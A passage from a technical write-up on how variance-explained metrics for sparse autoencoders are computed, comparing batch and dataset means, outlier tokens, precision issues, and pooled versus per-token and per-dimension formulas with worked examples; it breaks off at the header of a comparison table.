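Mixing texts within a batch lowers ρ quickly. If a batch of 4,096 tokens contains 128 tokens from each of 32 unrelated texts, only 3.1% of its pairs come from the same text. Even if ρ is 0.3 within each text, it is about 0.009 for the whole batch, and the FVE is 0.798. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, a study of how changing one latent affects the SAE at the next layer, Li (2026) shuffles a million activations at a time before cutting them into batches of 4,096. Subtracting batch means would lower the FVE very little there, but it could lower it far more in an evaluation script that reads one document after another.

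Image data can have the same problem. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, each image produces 49 activations, one for each cell of a 7 × 7 grid, so a batch of whole images contains groups of related vectors. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which uses SAEs to steer vision models, takes only one summary vector per image. These vectors should be nearly independent if the images are shuffled, but not if they are sorted by category.

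### Why training code uses batch means

During training, the mean of the full data set is often unknown, because the program generates activations as it goes and discards them after use. The mean of the current batch is available without extra work and is good enough for the purpose, which is to keep the loss on a stable scale.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues use the batch FVU in this way. They add to it a penalty on the latents and a second reconstruction loss for latents that rarely activate, and they divide this second loss by the same batch variance. The denominator does not depend on the SAE's weights, so for any one batch it changes only the size of the training step. Across batches, it also gives the same squared error more weight when the batch has less variance.

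Those properties suit a training loss, but the logged values make poor evaluation results. They come from training data, and each one describes the SAE at a different moment, on a single batch. A smoothed curve of them averages many ratios, each with its own mean. Li divides the loss for inactive latents by the squared distance from the batch mean, but computes the published FVUs on samples that were not used for training.

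*Beyond Interpretability* reports an FVU whose denominator is the squared distance from the batch mean, and states that this equals the total variance. This is true within a batch, but it is true of the whole evaluation set only if one batch contains the entire set or all the batch means are equal.

### Using the training mean on new data

A program can also reuse the mean of the training data for evaluation, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* and Delisle and Tan do. If ν is the training mean and μ the mean of the new data, the denominator becomes

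E|x − ν|² = V + |μ − ν|²

This is at least V, so the training mean can only raise the FVE. The increase is tiny when both samples are large and come from the same source. Delisle and Tan compute the mean over 5 million training tokens and test on 200,000 tokens from the same collection of Wikipedia articles. The aircraft study splits one set of images at random into training and test sets within each aircraft family. If its score function computes its own mean from the test activations, as scikit-learn's does, subtracting the training mean first doesn't change the score.

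The choice of mean affects the FVE when the new data's mean differs from the old data's. In the earlier example, where the second coordinate of all four activations rose by 2, Dictionary A's FVE was 0.48 relative to the new mean, (4, 5). Relative to the old mean, (4, 3), the denominator is 12.5 + 4 = 16.5, so the FVE is 1 − 6.5/16.5 = 0.61.

Both figures are legitimate, but they compare the SAE with different baselines. The training mean is a prediction available before seeing the new data, and an SAE can store it in b′. The mean of the new data is the best constant prediction in hindsight, so it is harder to beat.

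### Adding up the variance correctly

A program doesn't need to hold the whole sample in memory to use the dataset mean. It can keep four running totals: the number of tokens n, the sum of the activations, the sum of their squared lengths and the sum of the squared errors. At the end,

Σ|x − μ|² = Σ|x|² − |Σx|²/n

The squared lengths of the four tokens' activations sum to 150. The activations themselves sum to (16, 12), which has a squared length of 400. Their total squared distance from the mean is therefore 150 − 400/4 = 50, regardless of how the tokens are split into batches.

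When the mean is large, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and rounding can ruin the result. Adding 10,000 to the first coordinate of all four activations leaves their variance unchanged, but the two numbers become 400,320,150 and 400,320,100. Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, can store only every 32nd integer in this range. The nearest values it can store are 400,320,160 and 400,320,096, which differ by 64 instead of 50. Dictionary A's FVE would come out as 0.84, even with no earlier rounding.

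Double precision solves this, and so does subtracting a rough estimate of the mean from every activation before squaring. The program can also sum each batch's squared distances from the batch's own mean, then add the part between batches. In the example, the total is 32 + 2 + 16 = 50.

Rounding can also happen before the program computes any variance. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which values between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart. Li converts the activations to single precision before subtracting the mean, which avoids further loss but cannot restore digits already lost. Delisle and Tan compute the covariance of the activations in double precision.

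The choice of divisor can cause a smaller error. PyTorch's variance function divides by n − 1 by default, and NumPy's divides by n. If a program divides by B when averaging the squared errors but by B − 1 when computing the batch variance, the FVU is too low by a factor of (B − 1)/B. For independent tokens, this cancels the increase in FVU from using the batch mean. With B = 32, the batch mean raises an FVU of 0.20 to 0.206, and the B − 1 divisor brings it back to 0.20. The two effects don't cancel when tokens in a batch resemble one another. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, explained variance is a ratio of two variances, so the divisor cancels as long as both use the same one.

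### First tokens, padding and separators

Dictionary A looks good only because of one token, whose activation is (10, 3). The other three activations have a mean of (2, 3) and a total squared distance from it of 2, while their squared errors sum to 6, so the FVU is 3 and the FVE is −2. If the program drops the token but keeps the old mean, (4, 3), the squared distances sum to 14 and the FVE is 0.57. A filter must therefore apply to the mean as well as to the sums of squared errors and squared distances.

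Many programs put a special beginning-of-sequence token at the start of each text. In GPT-style models, an activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so this first token has the same activation every time, and in many models that activation is very large. Padding tokens, which are added to short texts so that all texts in a batch have equal length, can also produce many near-copies of one vector.

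The effect is easy to calculate if the SAE reconstructs the repeated vector q exactly. Let p be the share of such tokens in the sample, and let the MSE, μ and V describe only the ordinary tokens. Then

FVU = MSE / (V + p · |q − μ|²)

Repeated tokens therefore always lower the FVU, even though the dictionary reconstructs the ordinary tokens no better. Adding four perfectly reconstructed padding tokens at (0, 0) to the four-token example would lower Dictionary A's FVU from 0.20 to 0.10.

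Context length, the number of tokens the model processes together, affects the FVU because it determines p. Suppose the squared distance from q to μ is 1,000 times V and the FVU on ordinary tokens is 0.20. The FVU of the whole sample is then 0.023 if there is one token at q in every 128 tokens, and 0.134 if there is one in every 2,048.

Delisle and Tan measured this effect on a publicly released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, changing only the context length and which tokens they scored. They added no beginning-of-sequence token, but the longest contexts contained end-of-sequence tokens between texts.

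| Context length | Tokens scored | FVU | FVU outside the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 128 | All but the first position | 0.040 | 0.203 |
| 512 | All | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 512 | All but the first position | 0.086 | 0.191 |
| 2,049 | All | 0.119 | 0.178 |
| 2,049 | All but the separators | 0.122 | 0.178 |

The same SAE can leave either 2.4% or 12.2% of the variance unexplained. The last column, which leaves out the direction that the outliers dominate, hardly changes. With a context length of 128, the first positions make up 0.8% of the tokens, but removing them raises the FVU by 68%. Since removing tokens cannot increase the total error, those tokens must account for at least 41% of the total squared distance from the mean. In the longest contexts, removing 22 separators from 100,000 tokens raises the FVU by 2%.

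Dropping the first position isn't enough for every model. Delisle and Tan found that it reduces the first principal component's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share falls only from 99.9% to 99.7%, because other positions have massive activations too. In Gemma-2-2B, it falls from 77% to 67%, and to 15% when all special tokens are also dropped.

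### Excluding tokens by size

Some developers exclude tokens based on the length of their activations instead of their position. Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for the Qwen models, leaves extremely long activations out of training but doesn't specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan scored six of these SAEs with and without activations longer than five times the median length, which made up about 0.8% of the tokens.

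| Layer | k | FVU, all tokens | FVU, without extreme activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 1.021 | 0.240 |
| 7 | 100 | 1.103 | 0.208 |
| 18 | 50 | 0.225 | 0.329 |
| 18 | 100 | 0.149 | 0.277 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.074 | 0.284 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.063 | 0.242 |

The filter can raise or lower the score. At layer 7 it raises the score, because the SAEs reconstruct the extreme activations so badly that they do worse than predicting the mean on the full sample. At layers 18 and 30 it lowers the score, because the SAEs capture enough of those activations' very large squared distance from the mean to score higher on the full sample than on the ordinary tokens. The filter also reverses a ranking at layer 7, where the SAE with 100 active latents scores lower than the one with 50 on all tokens but higher on the ordinary ones.

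The exact cutoff can also matter. At layers 7 and 18, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median all remove the same share of tokens and give the same FVUs. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 removes nothing, and the FVU for k = 50 drops back from 0.284 to 0.074.

A score that leaves out extreme activations is suitable if those activations will be left untouched, but it would be misleading if the SAE's reconstructions will replace them. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on GPT-2 with and without these activations. On tokens below the cutoff, the SAE trained without them is slightly better, with an FVU of 0.093 against 0.094. On all tokens, its FVU is 3.53, against 0.004 for the SAE trained with them. When reconstructions replace the activations at every token, the language model's prediction loss is 5.32 with the SAE trained without extreme activations and 4.11 with the other.

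### The text and the size of the sample

SAEs usually reconstruct text like their training data better than other text. Li scored a public SAE that is apparently the one in the Pythia-160M table, with the same model, layer, width and k. It had an FVU of 0.071 on held-out text from the Pile, which it was trained on. Delisle and Tan reported FVUs of 0.119 and 0.122 on Wikipedia articles, for contexts of similar length. The difference in text is a plausible reason for the gap, but Li also excluded first positions and used far fewer activations.

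Those activations came from 512 positions, each in a different sequence of 2,048 tokens. Li reports a second, much larger sample for eight pairs of SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The eight training runs differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of the data.

| Layer | FVU on 512 activations | FVU on 1,048,576 activations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1090–0.1094 | 0.1128–0.1131 |
| 4 | 0.155–0.156 | 0.1543–0.1559 |

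At layer 3, the eight runs differ by at most 0.0004 on the small sample, but the two samples differ by almost 0.004, so the close agreement among runs doesn't show how large the sampling error is. All eight SAEs are evaluated on the same 512 activations, and an unusually easy set lowers all their FVUs together. A small shared sample can therefore be more reliable for ranking SAEs than for estimating any one SAE's FVU.

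The number of activations can also overstate the effective sample size. The aircraft study's test set has about 49,000 activations, but they come from about 1,000 images. Outliers can reduce the effective sample size further, since the FVU may depend mainly on how many extreme tokens the sample contains.

### Scoring a transformed activation

The denominator must be the variance of the vector the SAE is supposed to reconstruct, which is not always the full activation. To save computation, Bhattacharyya and colleagues select the coordinates that respond most strongly to changes in the input and train each SAE only on those. An FVU of 0.10 on the selected coordinates gives no information about the others.

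Gao and colleagues scale activations to length 1, which removes most of the influence of very long activations. For one of the GPT-2 dictionaries Gao and colleagues released, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the first principal component was 10.9 times the total FVU in the original space, but only 1.03 times the total in the normalized space.

Comparing scores on raw and normalized activations can therefore be misleading. Delisle and Tan's own GPT-2 SAEs have an FVU of 0.0044 on raw activations, while the larger of the two released dictionaries they tested has an FVU of 0.146 on normalized ones, which makes it look 33 times worse. Outside the first principal component, the figures are 0.141 and 0.151. The SAEs also differ in layer, width and k, so even this is not a controlled comparison, but most of the apparent gap comes from scoring them on different activations.

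Removing the first principal component is itself a change of target. If the SAE reconstructs that component almost perfectly and the component holds a share w of the variance, then

FVU without the component ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.89%, so the FVU grows by a factor of about 890, from 0.037% to the 33% mentioned earlier.

A change in training can even improve the score on one target while worsening it on another. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for the same model on whitened activations, rescaled so that the strongest directions no longer dominated, and reversed the rescaling before scoring. Whitening raised the total FVU from the standard SAE's 0.0004 to 0.0010 but lowered the FVU outside the first component from 0.32 to 0.20.

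*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) changes the target in a different way. Much of the activation at one layer can be predicted from an earlier layer, so *ReSAE* fits a linear map with a constant term from the earlier activation to the later one, subtracts the map's prediction, and trains the later SAE on the remainder, r. The baseline is then the map's prediction, which is much stronger than a constant. An SAE that reconstructs r as zero scores about 0 on the new target, but its reconstruction of the original activation is the map's prediction, which can already score well.

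To return to the original space, Poduval and colleagues apply the map to the reconstruction of the earlier layer and add the reconstruction of r. The error at the later layer is then

e_later = A · e_earlier + (r − r̂)

where A is the matrix of the linear map. If the earlier activation were exact, only the second term would remain. With a map that explains 70% of the variance and an SAE that explains 70% of r, the FVE in the original space would be 1 − 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.91. In practice, errors from earlier layers carry over and lower this figure.

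For Pythia-1.4B, the residual SAEs explain 69.6–83.2% of the variance of r, depending on k, and 78.0–86.4% of the variance of the original activations. Ordinary SAEs explain 82.3–90.2% of the variance of the original activations. The residual SAEs therefore score about 4 percentage points lower at both ends of the ranges when all scores use the original activations. Comparing their scores on r with the ordinary SAEs' scores would exaggerate this gap.

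The residual SAEs nevertheless did less damage to the language model than the ordinary SAEs at every k when reconstructions replaced the activations at four layers together and each SAE received the original activations as input. When later SAEs instead received activations that earlier replacements had altered, the ordinary SAEs did less damage at the lowest values of k, and the residual SAEs did less at k = 160 and 320.

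## Dividing once, per token or per coordinate

The pooled formula sums all squared errors and all squared distances from the mean before dividing. A program can instead compute a ratio for each token, coordinate, batch or layer and then average the ratios. On the four-token example, such variants give Dictionary A FVEs between −4.08 and 0.80 for the same reconstructions. The same identity gives the difference between the pooled and averaged values in every case.

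### The covariance identity

Split the data into groups, which can be as small as single tokens. For each group, let s be the squared error, t the squared distance from the mean, and r = s/t the group's own FVU. The pooled FVU is E[s]/E[t], where E is now the plain average over groups. Since s = r · t, and the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance,

pooled FVU = E[r · t] / E[t] = E[r] + Cov(r, t) / E[t]

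The term E[r], the average of the ratios, equals the pooled FVU when r and t are uncorrelated. If the SAE does relatively well on groups with a large spread, the covariance is negative, so the average of the ratios is higher than the pooled FVU.

For Dictionary A, with each token as its own group, the numbers are:

| Token | Squared error s | Squared distance t | Ratio r | Weight of r in the pooled FVU |
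|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 36 | 0.111 | 72% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.200 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.200 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.000 | 8% |
| Average | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0.378 | |

The covariance of r and t is −2.22, and dividing it by 12.5 gives −0.178. Adding this to the average ratio of 0.378 gives the pooled ratio of 0.200. The FVE is therefore 0.622 with one ratio per token and 0.80 with a single division. The last column also shows the difference. Both scores average the same four ratios, but the pooled score weights each ratio by its denominator.

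A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so the identity also limits the gap:

|pooled FVU − E[r]| ≤ sd(r) · sd(t) / E[t]

The formulas give nearly the same value when the ratios are similar across groups, or when the denominators are. The denominators depend only on the activations, so one can check the second condition before training any SAE.

### One ratio for each token

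In the post where he set out the pooled formula, Heimersheim called it FVU_A and contrasted it with a second formula, FVU_B:

FVU_B = E[ |x − x̂|² / |x − μ|² ]

FVU_B is the per-token FVU. Joshua Engels pointed out the difference to Heimersheim, who had compared his own pooled scores with published FVU_B scores. Heimersheim considers FVU_A the sensible definition, and when he discussed FVU_B with Lucius Bushnaq, neither could think of a natural quantity that it measures. He describes it as giving more weight to tokens near the mean and averaging relative improvements instead of absolute ones. In the example, Dictionary A has a squared error of 4 on both token 1 and token 4, but the error on token 4 counts nine times as much because that token's squared distance from the mean is one ninth of token 1's.

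A commenter objected that FVU_B looked like a bug, because it wasn't a fraction of the variance and its denominators could easily be zero or close to it. Heimersheim replied that, as far as he could tell, people treat the two as alternative definitions that one has to choose between.

The objection about the name is correct, as a constant prediction shows. Suppose an SAE has no active latents and always outputs (2, 3). Its four ratios are 64/36, 1/5, 1/5 and 0, which average 0.544, so its per-token FVE is 0.456. Its pooled FVE is −0.32. Always predicting the mean, (4, 3), gives 0 under both formulas, but the mean is the best constant only under the pooled one. The best constant under the per-token formula is an average that weights each token by 1/t, which here is about (2.33, 3) and has a per-token FVE of 0.474. A positive per-token FVE therefore doesn't prove that the latents contribute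 anything.

Near-zero denominators are a smaller problem than they sound, because t is a sum over hundreds of coordinates and all of them would have to be close to the mean at once. Suppose the activations follow a normal distribution with equal variance in d independent directions, and the size of the error does not depend on the distance from the mean. The average of 1/t is then 1/(d − 2) in units where the average of t is d, so

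per-token FVU = d/(d − 2) · pooled FVU

With d = 512, the per-token FVU is 0.4% higher. With d = 10 it is 25% higher, and with d = 2 it is infinite. Real activations do not spread their variance equally across directions, so the per-token FVU rises more than the number of coordinates suggests. A layer with 512 coordinates whose variance lies mostly along ten directions behaves more like the case d = 10.

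The per-token formula also has the advantage that a few extreme activations cannot dominate the denominator. In the earlier example, where one token in every 128 was a perfectly reconstructed copy of a distant vector, the pooled FVU fell from 0.20 to 0.023. The per-token FVU would be about 0.19 if the ordinary tokens are roughly equally far from the mean. The copies make up less than 1% of the average, and most of the drop from 0.20 to 0.19 comes from the copies pulling the mean slightly away from the other tokens.

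The per-token FVU can also be computed by subtracting the mean from each activation, scaling the result to length 1, scaling each error by the same factor as its activation, and taking the MSE summed over coordinates. The normalized MSE of 0.129 from the text-to-speech study is therefore also a per-token FVU of the unscaled activations, if the study subtracted the mean of the same sample and summed over coordinates.

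### When the two scores are proportional

Heimersheim plotted both scores for a range of SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. The scores were roughly proportional within each layer, but the ratio differed between layers. He concluded that either formula works for comparing SAEs if used consistently. He suggested that this makes sense if the SAEs do not perform systematically better or worse on tokens near the mean, since the denominator then adds only noise and an overall scale.

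That condition can mean two things. If the relative error r is unrelated to t, the covariance is zero and the two scores are equal. If instead the absolute error s is unrelated to t, then

per-token FVU = E[t] · E[1/t] · pooled FVU

The factor E[t] · E[1/t] is at least 1, and it is larger when the distances vary more. It does not depend on the SAE, so all SAEs on one layer would lie on a straight line through the origin, and a layer with a different spread of distances would have a different line, which is the pattern Heimersheim found.

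If switching from one SAE to another multiplies the error on every token by about the same factor, both scores change by about that factor, so they stay roughly proportional even when neither condition holds exactly. Such a uniform change in error is plausible for SAEs of the same design that differ only in width or sparsity.

Even if the same formula is used for every layer, the choice of formula can change which layer appears to be better reconstructed. Suppose the per-token FVU is 1.2 times the pooled FVU on one layer and 1.6 times on another. Pooled FVUs of 0.15 and 0.12 then correspond to per-token FVUs of 0.18 and 0.192, so the second layer looks better by pooled FVU but worse by per-token FVU.

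Within a layer, proportionality fails when two SAEs make their errors in different places. Dictionary B reconstructs tokens 2, 3 and 4 exactly and misses token 1 by (4, 0), so its only squared error is 16. The pooled FVU is 16/50 = 0.32, while the per-token FVU is (16/36)/4 = 0.111.

| Score | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled FVE | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Per-token FVE | 0.622 | 0.889 |

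Dictionary A scores 12 points higher than B under the pooled formula but 27 points lower under the per-token formula. Both results are correct. Dictionary B has the larger total error, but most of it falls on the one token far from the mean, where the per-token formula gives error the least weight.

Something similar would happen with the two GPT-2 SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained with and without extreme activations. Their pooled FVUs were 0.004 and 3.53 on all tokens, but 0.094 and 0.093 on ordinary tokens. If extreme tokens made up 1% of the sample, the per-token FVUs would be roughly 0.09 and 0.13. The SAE trained without extreme activations would still have the higher FVU, but by a factor of less than 1.5 instead of almost 900.

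The training objective can also create such a difference. Training an SAE to minimise the raw squared error minimises the numerator of the pooled FVU. Training it on activations that are each scaled to a fixed length gives every token similar importance, so the objective is closer to the per-token FVU. When SAEs trained in these two ways are compared, each formula is likely to give a better score to the SAE whose training objective resembles it.

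### The variance inside a single vector

A less obvious variant takes the variance over the coordinates of one vector. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, trained six kinds of SAE on image vectors to study whether their latents form hierarchies. They define the FVU as the average over data points of

Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

where x is a single data point. A single vector has no variance across tokens, so on a literal reading, Var must be the variance of its d coordinates around their own average.

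This score is undefined on the four tokens because the two coordinates of token 3, (2, 2), are equal, which makes the denominator zero. Token 4, (2, 3), has a ratio of 4 because its coordinates vary less than those of its error.

The variance of a vector's coordinates is 1/d times its squared distance from the nearest vector whose coordinates are all equal. The formula therefore compares the SAE with an unusual baseline, a predictor that uses one number for all d coordinates but can use a different number for each token. The numerator also leaves out any error that is the same in every coordinate, so a reconstruction that was too high by 5 in all of them would count as perfect. The residual-variance FVU similarly leaves out any error that is the same for every token.

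In practice, the preprocessing removes most of the difference from the per-token FVU. Grandien and colleagues subtract the mean from the vectors beforehand, so distances from zero are distances from the mean. The formula still ignores one direction, the one in which all coordinates increase equally. Their CLIP vectors have 768 dimensions, and this direction usually accounts for a negligible share of the squared length. The example has only two dimensions, so the effect is large. After centring, the four ratios are 0.111, 0.111, 1 and 1, and the FVE is 0.444 instead of the per-token 0.622.

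The cosine similarities in the same tables give a rough check on this reading. If c is the cosine of the angle between an activation and its reconstruction, the squared error is at least 1 − c² times the activation's squared length, with equality when the reconstruction has the best possible length. The TopK SAE for CLIP has an average cosine of 0.9441, which gives 0.109, close to its reported FVU of 0.1104. The exception is an SAE with a built-in hierarchy, trained on activations from Google's Gemma 4. It has the highest cosine of the six, 0.9452, but also the highest FVU, 0.2168, about twice the value its cosine gives. Its reconstructions may point in the right direction but have the wrong length, or the two measures may have been computed on differently processed vectors.

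Grandien and colleagues cite *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) for their choice of metrics. That paper describes the FVU in words, as the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the mean squared value of the mean-centred input. Taken literally, this is the pooled formula, which averages the numerator and denominator separately and then divides once.

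The results in the earlier paper suggest otherwise. Zaigrajew and colleagues report an FVU of 0.172 ± 0.026 for a TopK SAE with k = 64 on ImageNet. A pooled FVU is a single number for the whole sample, so it has no spread across images. The ± values for the accuracies in the same table match the standard deviation of individual right-or-wrong outcomes. For example, an accuracy of 0.930 has ± 0.255, and √(0.930 · 0.070) = 0.255. If the ± for the FVU is also a spread over images, the program must have computed a ratio for each image and then averaged the ratios.

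Given sd(r) = 0.026, the covariance identity implies that the pooled FVU would lie within 0.008 of 0.172 if the standard deviation of the squared distances were, say, 30% of their mean. For vectors of fairly uniform length, the uncertainty about the formula is therefore small compared with the differences between SAE designs in that table, where FVUs range from 0.002 to 0.172.

### One ratio for each coordinate

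The pooled FVU is also an average of each coordinate's FVU, weighted by that coordinate's variance. Weighting all coordinates equally gives the per-dimension FVU, which Heimersheim lists as a third version and credits to Engels.

For Dictionary A, the squared errors in the first coordinate sum to 8 and the squared distances from the mean sum to 48, a ratio of 0.167. In the second coordinate both sums are 2, so the ratio is 1. The unweighted average of the two ratios is 0.583, so the per-dimension FVE is 1 − 0.583 = 0.417. The second coordinate holds only 4% of the variance but has half the weight in this average. Dictionary B, which makes no errors in that coordinate, has a per-dimension FVE of 0.833.

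The r2_score function gives the same 0.417 with its "uniform_average" setting. According to the scikit-learn user guide, the "variance_weighted" setting puts more importance on high-variance outputs when the outputs' scales differ. In the guide's worked example, the score is 0.938 with "variance_weighted" and 0.936 with "uniform_average". The scores are close because the two outputs have almost the same variance. Their squared distances from the mean sum to 36.2 and 32.7, so the weights are 53% and 47%. In a language model whose largest coordinates hold most of the variance, the two scores can differ as much as they do for Dictionary A.

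Equal weights have been the default in scikit-learn since version 0.19. They are also the default in TorchMetrics, a PyTorch metrics library, according to Lightning AI's *Explained Variance*. Its explained variance function also uses the variance of the errors instead of their mean square. Dictionary A would score 0.458 with that function by default and 0.88 with variance weighting, so neither setting would give 0.80.

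Coordinates that never change need special treatment because their variance is zero. By default, scikit-learn gives such a coordinate a score of 1 if every prediction is exactly right and 0 otherwise. In the documentation's example, an error of 0.00000001 in one of three predictions gives a score of 0. If each of the four activations had a third coordinate that was always 5, and Dictionary A always reconstructed it as 6, the equal-weight FVE would fall from 0.417 to 0.278. The variance-weighted FVE would stay at 0.80, because the constant coordinate has zero weight. The pooled FVE would be 1 − 14/50 = 0.72, because it includes the extra errors. The variance-weighted setting therefore reproduces the pooled FVE only if every coordinate with errors has some variance.

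A more basic objection is that the per-dimension score depends on the choice of axes, because it averages over coordinates with equal weights. In the discussion of Heimersheim's formulas, Clive-Griffin, in *All of Oliver Clive-Griffin's Comments + Replies*, asked whether the squared lengths were the vector equivalent of the sums of squares in ordinary R², which would make the resulting score independent of rotation. Heimersheim agreed that this was the most sensible generalisation.

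Rotating the axes of the example by 45 degrees changes the per-dimension FVE. Each new coordinate has a squared distance of 25 and, for Dictionary A, a squared error of 5, which are half of the totals. Both ratios are 5/25 = 0.20, so the per-dimension FVE is 0.80. For Dictionary B, both ratios are 8/25 = 0.32, so the FVE is 0.68.

| Axes | Dictionary A, per-dimension FVE | Dictionary B, per-dimension FVE |
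|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.417 | 0.833 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The two rows have the same activations and errors, but the ranking is reversed. Equal weights make sense when each output is of interest by itself, as in a forecast of temperature and rainfall. The case for them is weaker with the coordinates of an activation, because researchers use SAEs expecting the interpretable directions to differ from the coordinate axes.

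A handful of coordinates with massive activations can dominate the score under the pooled formula, which is a real weakness. Equal weighting prevents this, but it makes errors in nearly constant coordinates very influential. An error of a given size in coordinate j counts in proportion to 1/Vⱼ, so halving the coordinate's standard deviation makes the same error count four times as much.

The two formulas agree if all coordinates have the same variance, and one can make that true by standardizing them. Divide every coordinate of the activations by its standard deviation, and divide the reconstructions by the same numbers. Each variance is then 1, the total variance is d, and the error in coordinate j becomes Mⱼ/Vⱼ, so

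pooled FVU of the standardized data = (1/d) · Σ Mⱼ/Vⱼ

The right side is the per-dimension FVU of the original data. For Dictionary A, the standardized squared errors are 1/3, 2, 2 and 1/3, which sum to 4.67. Dividing by the sum of the standardized squared distances, 8, gives 0.583, as before. A per-dimension score is therefore a pooled score on a rescaled activation, and comparing it with a pooled score on the raw activation has the same problem as any other comparison between different targets.

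### One ratio for each batch

Subtracting batch means instead of the dataset mean lowered Dictionary A's FVE from 0.80 to 0.706 when tokens 1 and 4 formed one batch and tokens 2 and 3 the other. That calculation still summed over both batches before dividing. If the program divides within each batch first, the ratios are 8/32 = 0.25 and 2/2 = 1, which average 0.625, so the FVE falls to 0.375.

In this example, the second drop occurs only because of the first. Relative to the dataset mean, the batches have ratios of 8/40 and 2/10, both 0.20, so averaging them gives the same result as dividing the totals. Subtracting each batch's own mean instead reduces the two denominators by very different amounts, which makes the ratios unequal and the covariance negative.

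The result also depends on which tokens share a batch. If tokens 1 and 2 are in one batch and 3 and 4 in the other, the squared distances from the batch means sum to 32.5 in the first batch and 0.5 in the second, while the squared errors sum to 5 in each. The ratios of error to distance are 0.154 and 10, and subtracting their average from 1 gives an FVE of −4.08. Shuffling the data can therefore change a batch-averaged score even when the SAE and the sample stay the same. Dictionary B gets 0.75 with either arrangement because it makes no errors in the batch with the small denominator.

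Batches of two are an extreme case. For batches of B independent tokens, both the spread of the ratios and the relative spread of the denominators shrink like 1/√B, so the gap shrinks like 1/B. If the squared error is unrelated to t, the average of the ratios exceeds the ratio of the sums by a factor of about

1 + (sd(t)/E[t])² / B

where t again refers to single tokens. With a standard deviation equal to the mean and B = 4,096, the excess is 0.02%.

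Rare extreme tokens can keep the gap large even then, because they make one batch's denominator very different from the others'. For example, ten batches might each have a squared error of 0.2. Nine have a squared distance of 1, and the tenth has 10 because it contains an extreme token that the SAE reconstructs exactly. The ratio of error to distance is 0.2 in nine batches and 0.02 in the tenth, so averaging over batches gives an FVE of 0.818. Dividing the total error by the total distance gives 1 − 2/19 = 0.895. The batch average limits the extreme token's influence to its own batch, so it behaves like something between the per-token and pooled scores.

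An incomplete last batch distorts the result in a separate way. If a program splits 10,000 tokens into batches of 4,096, the last batch has only 1,808 tokens, and a plain average over the three batches gives each of them 2.3 times the weight of any other token. Keeping running sums of the numerator and the denominator avoids all of these effects.

### One ratio for each layer

Some SAE variants reconstruct several activations at once. A crosscoder, which Anthropic (2024) introduced, reads from and writes to multiple layers, so one set of latents can describe features that several layers share. Each token then has an error and a total variance for each layer. A crosscoder can also span two models.

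Clive-Griffin was computing an FVU for each layer and taking the mean. He asked Heimersheim whether it would be better to join the layers' activations into one long vector and compute a single FVU from its squared length. Heimersheim advised against this because the layers might have very different norms and baseline variances. He suggested computing an FVU for each layer, averaging the results if they are all similar, and otherwise reporting them separately.

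The covariance identity supports this advice when each layer is treated as a group. The FVU of the joined vector is an average of the layers' FVUs, weighted by their total variances. Suppose an early layer has a total variance of 10 and an FVU of 0.40, and a late layer has a total variance of 1,000 and an FVU of 0.10. The joined FVU is 104/1,010 = 0.103, close to the late layer's own score, while the unweighted mean of the two layers' FVUs is 0.25. If the layers had similar FVUs, the joined and averaged scores would be similar whatever their variances. Heimersheim's condition for averaging is therefore also the condition under which the choice makes little difference.

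Activation scale often differs greatly between layers. The post *normalizing sparse autoencoders* shows that the mean and variance of activation lengths differ across the layers of GPT-2 small, and finds similar effects in LLaMA-2 and Gemma. Lengths include the offset that all tokens share, so they do not determine the total variance exactly, but a joined score on raw activations will often depend mostly on a few layers.

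Scaling each layer to a total variance of 1 before joining them would give every layer equal weight, just as standardizing does for coordinates. Scaling each layer to an average squared length of 1, as Gemma Scope does for its single-layer SAEs, would give them nearly equal weight. The total variance of a scaled layer is then 1 − m, so layers with a larger shared offset get less weight. In Heimersheim's K-means results with 4,096 clusters, m was 0.22 on layer 3 and 0.30 on layer 4, and the centred FVEs were 0.857 and 0.720. Joining the two scaled layers would give an FVE of 0.792, compared with 0.788 for the plain average.

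## What libraries and papers compute

Most published definitions of variance explained use the mean activation as the baseline and put the squared error in the numerator. They differ more in which mean they subtract and at what stage they divide, and many don't specify one of the two.

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post about TopK SAEs, defines R² as 1 − SSE/SST, where SSE is the total squared error and SST is the total squared distance from the mean. Because both are totals, the division happens once.

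Definitions in words tend to be less precise than formulas. An early Weights & Biases report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, describes explained variance as the MSE normalized by the overall variance. That sounds like the pooled formula, but the code could calculate it differently. *Metrics for Dictionary Learning*, the Kempner Institute's documentation for the Overcomplete library, gives only two reference points for the R² score, 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is as good as the mean. The pooled, per-token and per-dimension formulas all fit that description.

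The best evidence for two widely used tools is a 2025 report by Heimersheim, a user who read their code and posts as StefanHex. According to the report, SAEBench and SAELens (a library for training and analysing SAEs) both computed a ratio for each token.

The table compares these definitions with those from earlier sections. A dash means that the definition itself leaves the point open.

| Source | Baseline | Source of the mean | Numerator | Point of division | Tokens excluded | Version or date |
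|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
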